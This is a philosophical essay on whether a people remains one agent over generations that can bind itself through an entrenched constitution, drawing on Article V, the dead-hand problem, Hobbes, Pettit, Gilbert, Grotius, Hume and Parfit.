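# Does a People Persist Across Generations as One Agent That Can Bind Itself?

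## What it would take for a people to bind itself

A constitution is the body of fundamental law that sets up a country's offices of government, fixes how its legislature makes ordinary laws, and often lists rights that those laws may not override. Most written constitutions are entrenched, meaning that they are harder to change than ordinary laws. A parliament can usually repeal a tax law by a simple majority, but changing the constitution takes a larger majority, a referendum, or the agreement of several bodies.

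In a democracy entrenchment needs a defence, because it can stop a living majority from getting the laws it wants. One common defence is that entrenchment is a form of self-binding, or precommitment, in which an agent acts at one time to limit what it can do later. On this account the people lives under its own rule, not one imposed from outside, much as a smoker does when she hands her cigarettes to a friend. The defence works only if the people that made the constitution and the people that lives under it now are one agent. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers have disagreed about whether they are since the eighteenth century.

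### Ulysses and the mast

The usual illustration of self-binding comes from Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the men must tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Odysseus explains this to the crew in advance. When he hears the song, he longs to go to the Sirens and signals to the men to free him, but two of them add more rope. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

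Ulysses, tied to the mast and begging to be released, cannot complain that his crew are wronging him. They are following an order he gave with a clear head, knowing he would make this plea, so he is overruled only by himself. Suppose instead that a crew tied up their captain without his consent because they thought the song would harm him. He would benefit just as much, but he could complain that the crew had put their judgment in place of his.

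Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, applied the story of Ulysses to politics. In a passage that Elster (2000) quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, he argues that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying him. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked his comrades afterwards, which Homer's account of the scene doesn't mention. Elster reports that many later writers have seen whole constitutions the same way, as something the body politic creates to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide badly. The first part of his book, *Ulysses Revisited*, gives the reasons a single person may have for binding themselves, including passion, a change of preferences, and time-inconsistency, the habit of planning one thing for a future date and choosing another when the date arrives.

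Pettys (2008), in *Popular Constitutionalism and Relaxing the Dead Hand*, describes and then rejects the democratic version of the Ulysses comparison. The people, like Ulysses, give the order when they adopt the constitution. Judges are the crew, and life tenure shields them from the passions of the day as wax shielded the crew from the Sirens' song. If the comparison held, a court that struck down a popular statute would, like the crew, be enforcing the people's own considered will against a passing one.

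Spinoza's king, though, is one man, alive both when he issues the decree and when he is tempted to break it, whereas a people that lasts two centuries no longer has any of its original members.

### Entrenchment and Article V

Much of the debate concerns the United States Constitution, particularly Article V, which governs amendments. Under the text printed by the National Archives, either two thirds of both houses of Congress or a convention can propose an amendment. Congress must call a convention when the legislatures of two thirds of the states apply for one. Three quarters of the states must then ratify the proposal, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses.

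According to Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*, proposing an amendment in Congress takes 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives when every seat is filled and every member votes. Calling a convention to propose one takes 34 of the 50 states, and ratification takes 38. Thirteen states can therefore stop an amendment that the other thirty-seven want. An ordinary federal law needs only a simple majority of those voting in each house. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, the states have never brought about a convention under Article V, and the rules for running one remain unclear. The Constitution has 27 amendments, and the states ratified the first ten together in 1791, according to Educating with Evidence's *Amendments*.

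Article V also limits amendments in two ways. No amendment before 1808 could change certain clauses, one of which kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. And no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, a limit that has no end date.

Constitutions are entrenched to different degrees, and the American one is toward the rigid end. Tremmel (2019) notes in *Whose constitution?* that in the United Kingdom and Israel, which have no written constitution, an ordinary act of the legislature can in principle change constitutional rules. Many countries go further than the United States in entrenching rules. Tremmel cites the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who examined 735 past and present constitutions and found that 28 per cent contained at least one clause that no procedure could lawfully alter. Such clauses most often protect the system of government. In constitutions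 in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30 per cent of these clauses referred to basic rights. Roznai found no constitution that was entirely unamendable.

### The dead-hand problem

The American states ratified their constitution in the late 1780s. Everyone who took part has been dead for well over a century, yet their text still determines what a majority of living Americans can enact. The dead-hand problem is the question of why living citizens should accept rule by law that dead people made. Thomas Jefferson gave the problem its classic form in a letter of 1789. In *The Dead Hand Revisited*, Coan (2020) reviews the best replies and finds them inadequate.

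Entrenchment adds to the trouble with old law. A statute from 1900 comes from dead legislators, but a majority of today's legislators can repeal it, so if it survives, some of the responsibility is theirs. An entrenched clause can survive even though most citizens want it gone. Its drafters decided how large a majority would be needed to remove it, and they decided this for people who had no say. Pettys points out that citizens who pass an amendment also bind later majorities, until another supermajority comes together.

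The constitutional lawyer Akhil Reed Amar, whom Pettys quotes, imagines that the founders had made the federal taxing power amendable only with the consent of every individual, and that 99.9 per cent of Americans now wanted to change it. Few would call the result government by the people. Amar thinks that anyone who agrees has no principled reason to require more than a bare majority. That last step is hasty, because one can hold that a rule requiring unanimity hands power to the dead while a rule requiring two thirds mainly slows the living down. But a supermajority rule does sometimes leave a majority stuck with law it rejects, and that needs to be justified.

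The problem is more serious for some clauses than for others. In *The Aspirational Constitution*, Dorf (2012) starts from the view that a constitution burdens later generations by narrowing their choices, but he grants that the benefits of clear ground rules, such as the length of an official's term, can easily outweigh that burden. Few people object that an earlier generation decided how long senators serve. There is more dispute over broad guarantees like equal protection or free speech, where citizens disagree about what the words require.

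If the people bound itself, the problem of the dead ruling the living seems to disappear, just as Ulysses was not a tyrant over his later self when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

### People, population, electorate and state

Everything then depends on what "the people" refers to. The phrase slides easily between four things.

A *people* here means the body of citizens in whose name a constitution is made, including past and future members as well as present ones. The American founders wrote in this sense when they claimed to secure liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity" (preamble, reproduced in Constitutional Law Reporter's *United States Constitution*). Tremmel distinguishes the *demos*, the citizenry, from the *ethnos*, a nation understood as an ethnic group. Only the *demos* is at issue here, so a people need not share common descent.

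A *population* is everyone who lives in a territory at a given date. A Canadian who lives in Texas belongs to the population of the United States and must obey its laws, but she is not one of its people. The *electorate* is the citizens who can vote now. A citizen of sixteen belongs to the people but not yet to the electorate. A *state* is an organisation with offices, property and debts. When the United States repays a bond it issued thirty years ago, the state pays, even if every official who arranged the loan has retired.

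The differences matter because evidence about one of the four can be mistaken for evidence about another. The American state has clearly lasted since the eighteenth century, with a continuous line of officeholders, records and obligations. This doesn't show that the people is one lasting agent, because a state can persist as an organisation while the citizens it governs are a succession of different groups. It is easy to make a similar mistake about Article V. An essay from the Heritage Foundation lists four kinds of assembly that can take part in an amendment: Congress, an interstate convention, state legislatures and state conventions. All four are made up of representatives. Pettys notes that the text gives ordinary citizens no direct part in making federal law, and that only elected officials can start an amendment. When an amendment passes, certain assemblies have clearly acted, but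 it takes a further argument to show that the people has acted through them.

### Four conditions

"The people bound itself" is a short sentence with several claims packed into it. For it to be true, and for it to answer the dead-hand problem, four things have to hold:

1. At the founding there was one agent, and not only many persons.
2. The agent that the rule holds later is the same agent.
3. What the agent did was bind itself, and not bind someone else.
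4. The act gives the later agent a reason to comply.

Ulysses clearly meets all four conditions, which is why his story persuades so easily. For a people, each condition is open to dispute, and because the defence needs all four, a critic need only show that one fails. A critic who succeeds refutes the claim that citizens must keep the constitution because they, as a people, bound themselves to it. The critic has not shown that citizens may ignore it, since they may have other reasons to keep it.

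**One agent at the founding.** Ulysses was already one agent when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Thousands of voters and delegates who favour the same document may just be thousands of individuals with similar opinions. To count as one agent, they need a procedure for forming a judgment as a group and acting on it. Stephen Holmes, a theorist of constitutional democracy, argues in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* that a people has no such will to begin with, because it can make collective choices only under a rule it did not choose. Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli, whom Tremmel quotes, holds that the sovereign people and the norm that gives it authority come into being together, so that before the norm there are only individuals. If either is right, the American people was not yet an agent that could bind itself in 1787.

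Even if the founders did form one agent, the rule binds that agent only for as long as it exists, and its members have all died. Richard Hooker in the 1590s and Edmund Burke in 1790 believed that a political body outlives its members and keeps its identity. Jefferson denied this, holding that one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another. Pettys denies it too, arguing that Americans past and present are not literally one self. Writers in this debate often use *generation* to mean the adults alive at a given date. That group changes every day as some people die and others come of age, so there is no single moment at which one agent hands over to another. This makes it hard for sceptics to say where one agent ends and the next begins, but it does not prove that there is one agent throughout.

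**Binding itself and not another.** A rule can bind people other than its makers even when no time has passed. The clause that protected the slave trade until 1808 restricted Congress, but it harmed the people whom traders shipped to America, who had no part in making it. A majority can likewise entrench a rule that burdens only a minority. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, asks whether legislatures that write constitutions bind themselves or bind others to enlarge their own freedom of action. Elster was once the best-known user of the Ulysses comparison, but came to accept that constitutions may bind others. Noah Webster, writing in the 1780s, thought that any constitution claiming to be perpetual plainly did so, and said that its makers had as little authority over posterity as over "a nation in Asia".

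The condition also needs to be stated separately from persistence, because an agent can last for centuries and make rules only for others. A university that sets entrance requirements, for example, is a lasting agent that binds its applicants.

**A reason to comply.** Homer's ropes held Ulysses whether or not he saw any reason to stay put. A constitution depends on officials and citizens to enforce it, and they are themselves subject to the temptations it is meant to guard against. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could take the place of the ropes and why, for instance, a popular president would respect a limit that blocks something most of the country wants. The founding act can constrain officials and citizens only if they see it as a reason to comply.

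But a person's own past decision is not always a reason. A woman who vowed at twenty never to marry is the same woman at forty, and the vow concerned nobody else, yet few would say that she does wrong if she now marries. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes 1988) opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. On Tremmel's reading, Rousseau also thought of the people as a single body that stays the same over time. So he could grant that the people is one agent that persists and still deny that its past decisions bind it today.

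Ulysses differs from the woman with the vow because an enchantment produced his later wish, and he knew in advance that it would. A drafter who fears a panic or a demagogue can say something similar about the electorate. That is much harder to say of citizens who have argued over a question for twenty years and come to a different view from their ancestors. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses largely because, he argues, most constitutional disputes are between people who are thinking clearly. Showing that a people is one lasting agent therefore isn't enough to explain why its earlier judgment should outrank its later one.

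## How many persons can act as one agent

The Americans who supported the Constitution in 1787 and 1788 bound themselves as one people only if their separate votes and speeches together amounted to the act of one agent.

### Hobbes and the single representative

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an influential account of how many persons can act as one agent in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he borrows his terms from the theatre. Someone who speaks or acts for another is an "actor", and whoever owns what the actor does is the "author". If a merchant sends a clerk to sign a contract, the merchant is the author, and the contract binds him as if he had signed it himself, provided the clerk kept to his instructions. Hobbes adds that nobody is obliged by a covenant unless he is an author of it.

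Hobbes thinks a crowd becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents all its members with the consent of each. The crowd is one because its representative is one, so the members need not agree about anything else.

If the representative is an assembly, its majority speaks for it. Hobbes reasons that opposing votes cancel out, which leaves the surplus as the only voice that nobody contradicts. An assembly that often ties is often "mute". An assembly in which every member has a veto is no representative at all, because disagreement will silence it when the stakes are highest. The United States had a rule of this sort before 1787. Amending the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, required the approval of all thirteen state legislatures, as the constitutional lawyer Sanford Levinson recounts in *Popular Sovereignty and the United States Constitution* (2014).

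Hobbes's theory gives the self-binding defence one agent at the founding, but only if every individual consents. Many delegates voted against the constitution, and most adults had no vote. Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that anyone who freely joins an assembly has agreed to accept what its majority decides. That argument may cover a delegate who lost the vote, but it doesn't cover a farmer who stayed at home or a slave.

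### What a group agent needs

The philosopher Philip Pettit keeps Hobbes's idea that a group needs a voice, and asks what kind of voice is enough. *Five elements of group agency* (2023), which builds on his earlier work with Christian List, starts with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child. They act together, but they are not yet a group agent, because nothing about how they are organised settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church has standing procedures, so there is usually some fact about how it would respond if circumstances changed.

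On Pettit's account, a group agent pursues its goals across varied situations, relying on some picture of each. Its members must go along with it knowingly, though not necessarily gladly. Pettit's example is a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation. Members must also accept some voice as speaking for the group. That voice settles the group's intentions by announcing them, rather than reporting a view the group already had, as when a club's rules give its committee the last word on what the club will do. A group with such a voice can also make commitments that others can rely on. Pettit counts trade unions, political parties and states as group agents, but he doesn't list peoples.

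### Why majority voting is not enough

Hobbes thought that a majority could speak for the group. It can on a single yes-or-no question, barring a tie, but majority voting can run into problems when questions are connected.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cora sit on a committee that has to decide whether to adopt a rule. They agree to adopt it if, and only if, it is within their authority and it is needed. They vote like this:

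| | Within our authority? | Needed? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

Each member's beliefs are consistent. But if the committee believes whatever most of its members believe, no agent can act on all of its beliefs. It believes that the rule is within its authority, that the rule is needed, that these two things are enough to justify adopting it, and that it shouldn't adopt it.

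The committee has only four consistent positions, and each overrules at least one majority. If it accepts both premises and adopts the rule, it overrules the majority on the conclusion. If it rejects the rule as unnecessary, it overrules the majority on need, and if it rejects the rule for lack of authority, it overrules the majority on authority. If it denies both premises and rejects the rule, it overrules both of those majorities.

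Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises the doctrinal paradox, a legal puzzle about courts with several judges. According to Pettit, later proofs extend the problem to roughly any method that derives the group's view on each issue only from the members' views on that issue. One exception is letting Ann decide everything, which is why Hobbes's single ruler escapes the dilemma and his assembly does not. But Pettit suspects that such a group is really just Ann acting with helpers.

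His own remedy is a straw vote, in which the members vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If it clashes, they decide together which of the votes to give up. If they can't agree to give any up, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve. Other remedies fix in advance which votes count. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, contrasts voting on the premises and letting them settle the conclusion with voting on the conclusion directly. With its members' views unchanged, Ann's committee adopts the rule if it votes on the premises and rejects it if it votes on the conclusion, so the committee's view depends on its procedure as well as on what its members think.

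Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that every group that professes purposes will run into the dilemma and have to impose consistency on itself. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) attribute to both Pettit and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the demand that a community's choices be as coherent as one person's, which Dworkin called "integrity". A whole country may not need to be that consistent, since parliaments often tax and subsidise the same industry and continue to function. But the self-binding defence needs a good deal of consistency. Ulysses could hold himself to his earlier judgment because he had made one definite judgment.

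The dilemma does not justify entrenchment, because it gives a reason to overrule some majority but no reason to overrule the living majority rather than an earlier one. A court that strikes down a popular statute because it conflicts with an older clause does overrule a majority for the sake of consistency, as the committee must. But Pettit's straw vote lets the members decide that the older vote was the mistake, whereas entrenchment settles in advance that the newer vote loses unless a supermajority steps in.

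### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of social groups, starts her account from joint commitment rather than a decision procedure. Two people out for a walk together do more than individually intend to go along the same road. They are, in her words, "committed as a body", and she calls people who are jointly committed in this way a plural subject. She thinks that theorists who mention only individual intentions miss this.

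A joint commitment creates obligations. If two people are walking together and one turns down a side road without a word, the other has a complaint that a stranger walking beside her wouldn't have. Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation* applies this idea to whole countries. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's central claim is that membership of a political society consists in being under an obligation to support its institutions. Gilbert holds that these obligations come from the joint commitment itself, not from general moral principles. An agreement is enough to create a joint commitment, but people can also create one without agreeing to anything.

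This looks promising for a people that has no constitution yet. The rescuers on the beach could well be a plural subject in Gilbert's sense, although Pettit denies that they are a group agent. Perhaps the Americans who fought together for independence were a plural subject too.

Part of the difficulty is scale. According to the journal's review, her later book, *Joint Commitment*, begins with pairs of people who walk together or paint a room, and extends the account to large populations that support political institutions over long periods. Two walkers can each see that the other has joined in, but millions of strangers can't, and if no agreement is necessary, it is hard to say who is included. Someone who opposed the constitution throughout and then paid his taxes may have committed himself to his fellow citizens, or he may only have wanted to avoid prison.

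Even when a joint commitment clearly exists, the group still needs a way to decide what to do when its members disagree, as when two people walking together reach a fork and prefer different paths. A joint commitment might make a people a "we" before it has a constitution, but the people would still need a procedure to choose a constitution.

### Who chose the procedure?

The thirteen states had legislatures, courts and voting rules in 1787, so by Pettit's test each state was a group agent. The American people as a whole had no assembly and no voting rule. The Philadelphia convention drafted a constitution, and state conventions voted to accept or reject it. Voting on a finished package avoids the discursive dilemma because there is only one question to answer, but whoever puts the package together makes most of the choices. One of Pettit's remedies is for a committee to work out every consistent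 combination and let the members pick. In 1787 the states were offered only one new combination, so a citizen who wanted both a stronger Congress and a bill of rights couldn't vote for that.

In *Federalist* 40, James Madison, one of the drafters of the US Constitution, defended the convention's irregularities by arguing that strictly following legal forms would make the people's right to change its government meaningless. He also conceded that a people cannot act all at once of its own accord, so a few citizens have to start with proposals that nobody has authorised.

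Carl Schmitt, a German jurist whom Levinson quotes, held that a people can express its will independently of any prescribed procedure. Ann's committee gives a reason to doubt this. If three people with settled opinions have no joint view until they choose a procedure, several million are unlikely to have one. Schmitt's claim is most plausible where nearly everyone agrees. If more than three quarters of a group accept each of two premises, fewer than half can reject one or both, so a majority must accept both and the clash can't arise. But the more linked points there are, the more agreement this guarantee requires. Ten points require more than 95 per cent agreement on each, and a constitution has many more than ten.

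Holmes argues for entrenching basic procedures. As the Hungarian philosopher János Kis summarises his reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), individuals are not a collective agent until they settle on a way of deciding, and they can decide nothing of substance while that way of deciding is always open to change. A meeting that reopened the question of how to vote before every vote would never reach its agenda. On this view, founders who make the basic procedures hard to change give later generations a power to act together that they would otherwise lack, rather than restricting a people already fully able to govern itself.

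In Kis's account, Waldron replies that settling on a voting rule is "procedural pre-decision" rather than precommitment "properly so-called". Ulysses wanted to rule out one particular act, swimming to the Sirens, whereas a community that adopts a voting rule rules out no particular decision, and whatever the vote produces will be valid. This is a strong objection to stretching Holmes's argument to cover entrenched rights. A ban on established churches, for example, removes an option and doesn't enable anyone to hold a vote.

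Kis replies that choosing a procedure can be a way of disabling oneself. He grants that some choices are neutral, such as whether a simple society traces descent through the father or the mother. But he argues that political procedures differ in how likely they are to produce correct decisions. A single voter among millions has little reason to study a referendum question, because one vote has almost no effect on the result, while a member of parliament has a vote that might matter and public money to pay for advice. A community that chooses representative government over direct popular votes therefore rules out a set of decisions that are more likely to be wrong, without knowing in advance which ones they are. It does this even if its citizens are never overcome by panic or temptation. Kis adds that once a group has a procedure, its decisions belong to the group as a whole, even when some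 members disagree with them. Whether the group also governs itself depends on how far it treats its members as equals.

How well this works depends partly on facts about representatives, who may know more than voters and still serve their donors. But even if Kis is right about representatives, his view implies that no collective agent existed beforehand to choose the procedure, because he and Holmes both hold that people become a collective agent by settling on one.

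This invites a regress. If a majority of the inhabitants voted for majority rule, we can ask why the majority's wish counted in that vote. If an earlier rule made it count, somebody must have chosen that rule, and so on. *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a note in the Texas Law Review, looks for an answer in the debates over ratifying the American Constitution.

Hobbes stops the regress with unanimity. If every person consents, each has decided for himself and they need no group procedure. That would work, but no sizable country has had unanimous consent.

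Pettit's account suggests a more realistic way to stop it. Someone proposes a first procedure, others go along, and at some point enough people follow it to form a group agent, without ever having chosen the procedure as a group. A village football club can start like this, when one enthusiast writes out some rules and the others turn up and play by them. The club never chose to exist, but it can now make decisions and even bind itself, for instance by ruling that it will never sell its ground without a two-thirds vote.

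For a country, this means a people could bind itself by its later decisions but not by its first constitution. So the ten amendments of 1791 are a better candidate for self-binding than the text of 1787, because they were adopted through a procedure already in place. Going along is a weak basis for authority, though. Pettit's worker with no other way to eat helps make the company an agent, but that alone doesn't give the company a right to his obedience.

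### The people as make-believe

Some writers conclude that no such agent has ever existed. The historian Edmund Morgan, on whom Levinson relies, wrote that "Government requires make-believe". Until the seventeenth century, rulers could justify their power by claiming that God had appointed them. When that stopped working, they claimed that the people had. Morgan thought that both stories allow the few to govern the many. Levinson calls popular sovereignty a "constitutive fiction", similar to the social contract, because nobody could prove to a sceptic that it exists. He also points out that many kinds of government have relied on it. Defenders of the British kings said that the people had authorised the king to rule alone, and Leninists have claimed to speak for a people that cannot yet see its own interests.

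In *The Problem of "Popular" "Sovereignty"* (2025), Balkin and Levinson argue that Hobbes and Locke replaced one fiction with another by assuming that the people is a coherent, self-aware entity that can confer authority on a government. They describe this entity as always asleep, because it leaves governing to its representatives. They ask how it could wake to replace a government that resists reform, and who decides who belongs to the people. They would still keep the idea of popular sovereignty in some new form, because people continue to rely on it to judge whether a government is legitimate.

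A people can be real even if somebody invented it. Banks are inventions too, and they own buildings. Martin Loughlin, in *On constituent power*, describes the concept of constituent power as what turns a "crowd" into a "people", though he allows that it expresses an aspiration whose institutional form is uncertain. Pettit's test is whether the members accept some voice as their own, and the American case is weak on this test. Levinson quotes Madison's boast in *Federalist* 63 that the new system brought the "total exclusion of the people, in their collective capacity" from government. Voters in California can pass a law by referendum, but Americans as a whole cannot. But Pettit also argues, in *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy*, that popular sovereignty fits a state that divides power among several bodies better than one in which a single leader or assembly speaks for everyone.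 Even so, he is describing a people that already has a constitution.

If the people is a fiction, its founding act can't bind in the way that other fictions' acts do, because those depend on an existing legal authority. Hobbes observes that a hospital or a bridge can have someone to act for it, so an overseer may collect money for the bridge's upkeep. But he adds that such things can't authorise anyone. The overseer's power comes from the bridge's owners or governors, so there must be a civil government before anyone can act for a bridge. A company's contracts similarly depend on courts and company law to bind it. The people's founding act can't depend on courts or law in this way, because it is supposed to be the source of their authority.

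A fiction can also bind those who rely on it. A president who claims his powers under a document made in the people's name can't fairly disown the limits in the same document, whether or not the people ever existed as an agent. This gives officials a reason to comply, but a citizen who has never claimed any power under the constitution could reject the fiction without contradicting herself.

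## What makes a people the same after its members are replaced

Even if all of these doubts could be answered, and the American people did act as one agent in 1787 and 1788, anyone defending entrenchment as self-binding would still have to show that the agent living under the Constitution today is the same agent that made it. "The same" here means numerically the same, that is, one thing that exists at two dates. Likeness isn't enough, since one identical twin doesn't owe what the other borrowed. Nor does identity require much likeness, since a woman of seventy still owes an unpaid loan she took out as a student of twenty, even if she has little in common with her younger self.

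A person has a body that can be followed from one date to another, but the members of a people all eventually die. If it is the same people two centuries later, something other than its individual members must make it so, and writers have disagreed since antiquity about what that is.

### Courts, legions and choruses

The Roman jurist Alfenus, writing in the first century BC, considered whether a lawsuit became a different case when some of the judges hearing it stepped down and others took their places. He answered that it would be the same case even if every judge had changed. In the same way, he argued, a legion is the same after many of its soldiers have died and been replaced, a people is the same as it was a hundred years earlier though nobody from that time is alive, and a ship is the same after repairs have replaced all its planks. He added that, according to the philosophers, tiny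 particles leave our bodies every day and others replace them, so if new parts made a new thing, none of us would be the person we were last year. Alfenus concluded that a thing stays the same as long as its form does.

Alfenus's examples of a court, a legion and a ship are less alike than he suggests. A court and a legion have rules about who replaces whom, since someone appoints each new judge and an officer enrols each recruit. A ship has no such rules and stays the same as long as the shipwright doesn't replace too many planks at once. He doesn't explain whether a people is more like a court or legion, or more like a ship.

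The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius cites Alfenus and gives a fuller account. In *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*, a chapter of *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he describes a people as a body whose parts follow one another, with newcomers replacing those who die. He compares it to a river, which keeps its name while the water changes. He thinks a people also keeps one "spirit", a Roman lawyer's term that he uses to mean the shared civil life from which sovereign power arises. While that life continues, he thinks, the people is the same after a hundred or even a thousand years.

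This allows Grotius to explain how a people ends. A people ends if all its members die, in an earthquake for instance, but it can also end while they live on. When Rome punished the city of Capua, it let the inhabitants stay but abolished their senate, public council and magistrates and sent a prefect to govern them, so the Capuans became only a multitude. A people that emigrates together, however, continues to exist if it keeps its form.

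Grotius also defends the custom of addressing the living as if they had done what their ancestors did. A Roman named Piso told the Athenians that they weren't Athenians, because the real ones had died out and left a mixture of nations. He then reproached them for Athens's feeble resistance to Philip of Macedon centuries earlier. Grotius takes this as a sign that Piso knew they were still the same people. This is weak evidence, though, because people often talk this way loosely. English football supporters born in the 1990s, for example, say that "we" won the World Cup in 1966.

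In *Politics*, Aristotle ties a city's identity to its form of government. He considers comparing a city to a river, which we call the same although its water changes, but prefers to compare it to a chorus. The same performers may sing in a tragedy and then in a comedy, and we count two choruses because the arrangement has changed. A city is a community of citizens under a form of government, so a different kind of government makes it a different city, even if it keeps its name and every inhabitant. By the same reasoning, a city can remain the same while all its inhabitants are replaced.

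Grotius replies that when a people changes its government, it only exercises the same rights in a different way. He holds that the Romans were the same people under their kings, consuls and emperors. Even under an absolute king, he argues, sovereignty belongs to the people as the body whose head is the king. If an elective monarchy loses its royal family, power returns to the people.

The two views differ on the French Revolution. In June 1789 the deputies of the Third Estate, who represented commoners, declared themselves the National Assembly. France adopted a written constitution in 1791 and became a republic a year later. Nearly all of its inhabitants were the same persons throughout. On Grotius's view, the same French people had changed its government, while on Aristotle's, one city had replaced another.

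Neither answer does much to support the defence of entrenchment as self-binding. If Grotius is right, a people survives the complete replacement of its constitution. The French could then adopt new constitutions in 1791, 1793 and 1795 and remain the same people, so their identity gave them no reason to keep any of the three. If Aristotle is right, the body that made a new constitution was not the body that lived under it, so the founders were making rules for a successor.

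By Aristotle's test, a people stays the same from its founding for as long as it keeps its constitution. But it would be circular to argue from this that citizens have a duty to keep their constitution because they are the people that made it, since they are that people only because they have kept it. Someone could still say that a new constitution would destroy the present people, though on Aristotle's own comparison it would do so only in the way that moving from tragedy to comedy destroys a chorus, and the singers may not object to that.

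### The self as a republic

All this assumes that a person's persistence is the easy case, against which we measure the persistence of a people. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), instead uses a republic to explain how a person persists. When he looks inside himself he finds heat, cold, love, hatred and other perceptions, but never a self that has them. He thinks that a mind is a system of perceptions linked by cause and effect, and that nothing resembles it more than a republic. Government ties the members of a republic together, and they give rise to others who carry on the same republic. Just as a person can change character and stay the same person, a republic can change its laws and constitutions as well as its members and stay the same republic, so Hume agrees with Grotius about revolutions.

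But Hume calls this identity "fictitious". He thinks that, strictly speaking, a thing that loses any part is no longer the same thing. We call it the same because our attention passes so smoothly from each stage to the next that we seem to be looking at one unchanging object. This happens more easily when the change is gradual or small in proportion to the whole, and when the parts serve a common purpose, as a ship's do. We also allow rapid change in things like rivers, because we expect it. In one of his examples, a brick church falls into ruin and the parish rebuilds it in stone, to a modern design. Nothing connects the two buildings except their relation to the parishioners, who still call them the same church.

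If he is right, Americans are as entitled to call themselves the people of 1787 as the woman of seventy is to call herself the student who took out the loan. The self-binding defence needs more than this comparison, because it can also lead us to think less of the woman's identity over time, and so to give her earlier acts less weight.

Derek Parfit (1973) says in *Later selves and moral principles* that the survival of a nation just involves continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest of England in 1066 weakened those continuities, and it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. In Parfit's view, once we know how far they weakened, there is no separate fact left to discover about whether a nation ceased to exist. We sometimes divide English history into successive nations, such as Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England, and he thinks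 this does no harm. He thinks persons are similar, and calls this the Complex View. He contrasts it with the Simple View, on which being the same person is a further fact that must hold completely or not at all. Parfit (1982) again groups persons with other complex things that persist, such as ships and nations.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) also explains why it matters whether we compare persons to nations or nations to persons. When someone compares one thing to another, he usually relies on the common view of the second thing. Most of us believe that a nation's existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together on a territory and acting together in certain ways, but that our own existence involves more than that. So saying that persons are like nations makes a person's unity look looser, while saying that nations are like persons makes a nation's unity look tighter.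 Someone who compares a people to Ulysses is doing the latter, because he attributes to a group the unity that we normally attribute to a man but not to a group.

### Direct links and chains of links

*Reasons and Persons* distinguishes two relations between a person at one time and at another. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or still having a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many direct links over a day as there are in nearly every actual life. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man may remember almost nothing of a particular week twenty years ago, but if he was strongly connected each day to the day before, he is continuous with the man he was that week.

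Of continuity and strong connectedness, only continuity could be what makes someone the same person over time. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, because each day can have strong links to the day before while the first and last days have hardly any to each other. Continuity is transitive because it requires only an unbroken chain of these strong links.

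A simple model, which no country fits exactly, applies the distinction to a people. In it, adults are spread evenly over the ages from 20 to 80, everyone dies at 80, and nobody moves in or out. The only direct link between two dates is that the same person is an adult at both. Someone who is an adult now was already one *t* years ago if she is at least 20 + *t* today, so the share of today's adults who were adults then is (60 − *t*) / 60.

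| Years between the two dates | Adults at the later date who were already adults at the earlier one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 60 | 0% |

If the model starts in 1787, no founding adult is left by 1847. Yet 83 per cent of the adults of 1797 were already adults in 1787, and the same share carries over in every later decade to the present. (The people who drop out each decade are always the oldest, so none of the founding adults remain after six decades, although multiplying the shares would suggest that about a third do.) If we borrow Parfit's figure of one half as the mark of strong connectedness, the adults of 1787 are strongly connected to those of 1817, and those of 1817 to those of 1847, but the adults of 1787 and 1847 have no members in common. People died younger in the eighteenth century, and Jefferson calculated that half of the adults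 alive at any date would be dead in about nineteen years, rather than the model's thirty.

A people in this model has continuity with its founders but, after sixty years, no connectedness. Which of the two matters depends on what we want to explain. Continuity lets us reasonably speak of one people with a long history. For obligations, Parfit's work suggests looking to connectedness, which he thinks is more important in both theory and practice. In the 1973 essay he adds that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. If the founders' commitment followed this rule, it would have had nearly its full weight in 1797 and none by 1847.

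A defender of the founding could answer that the model counts the wrong links. Parfit lists carrying out an earlier intention as a direct link, and Americans who elect a new House of Representatives every two years are carrying out a plan made in 1787. But people often carry out other people's plans, as when a daughter finishes the house her father left half built. To count the election as a link within one agent's life, we must already assume that the planners and the voters are one agent.

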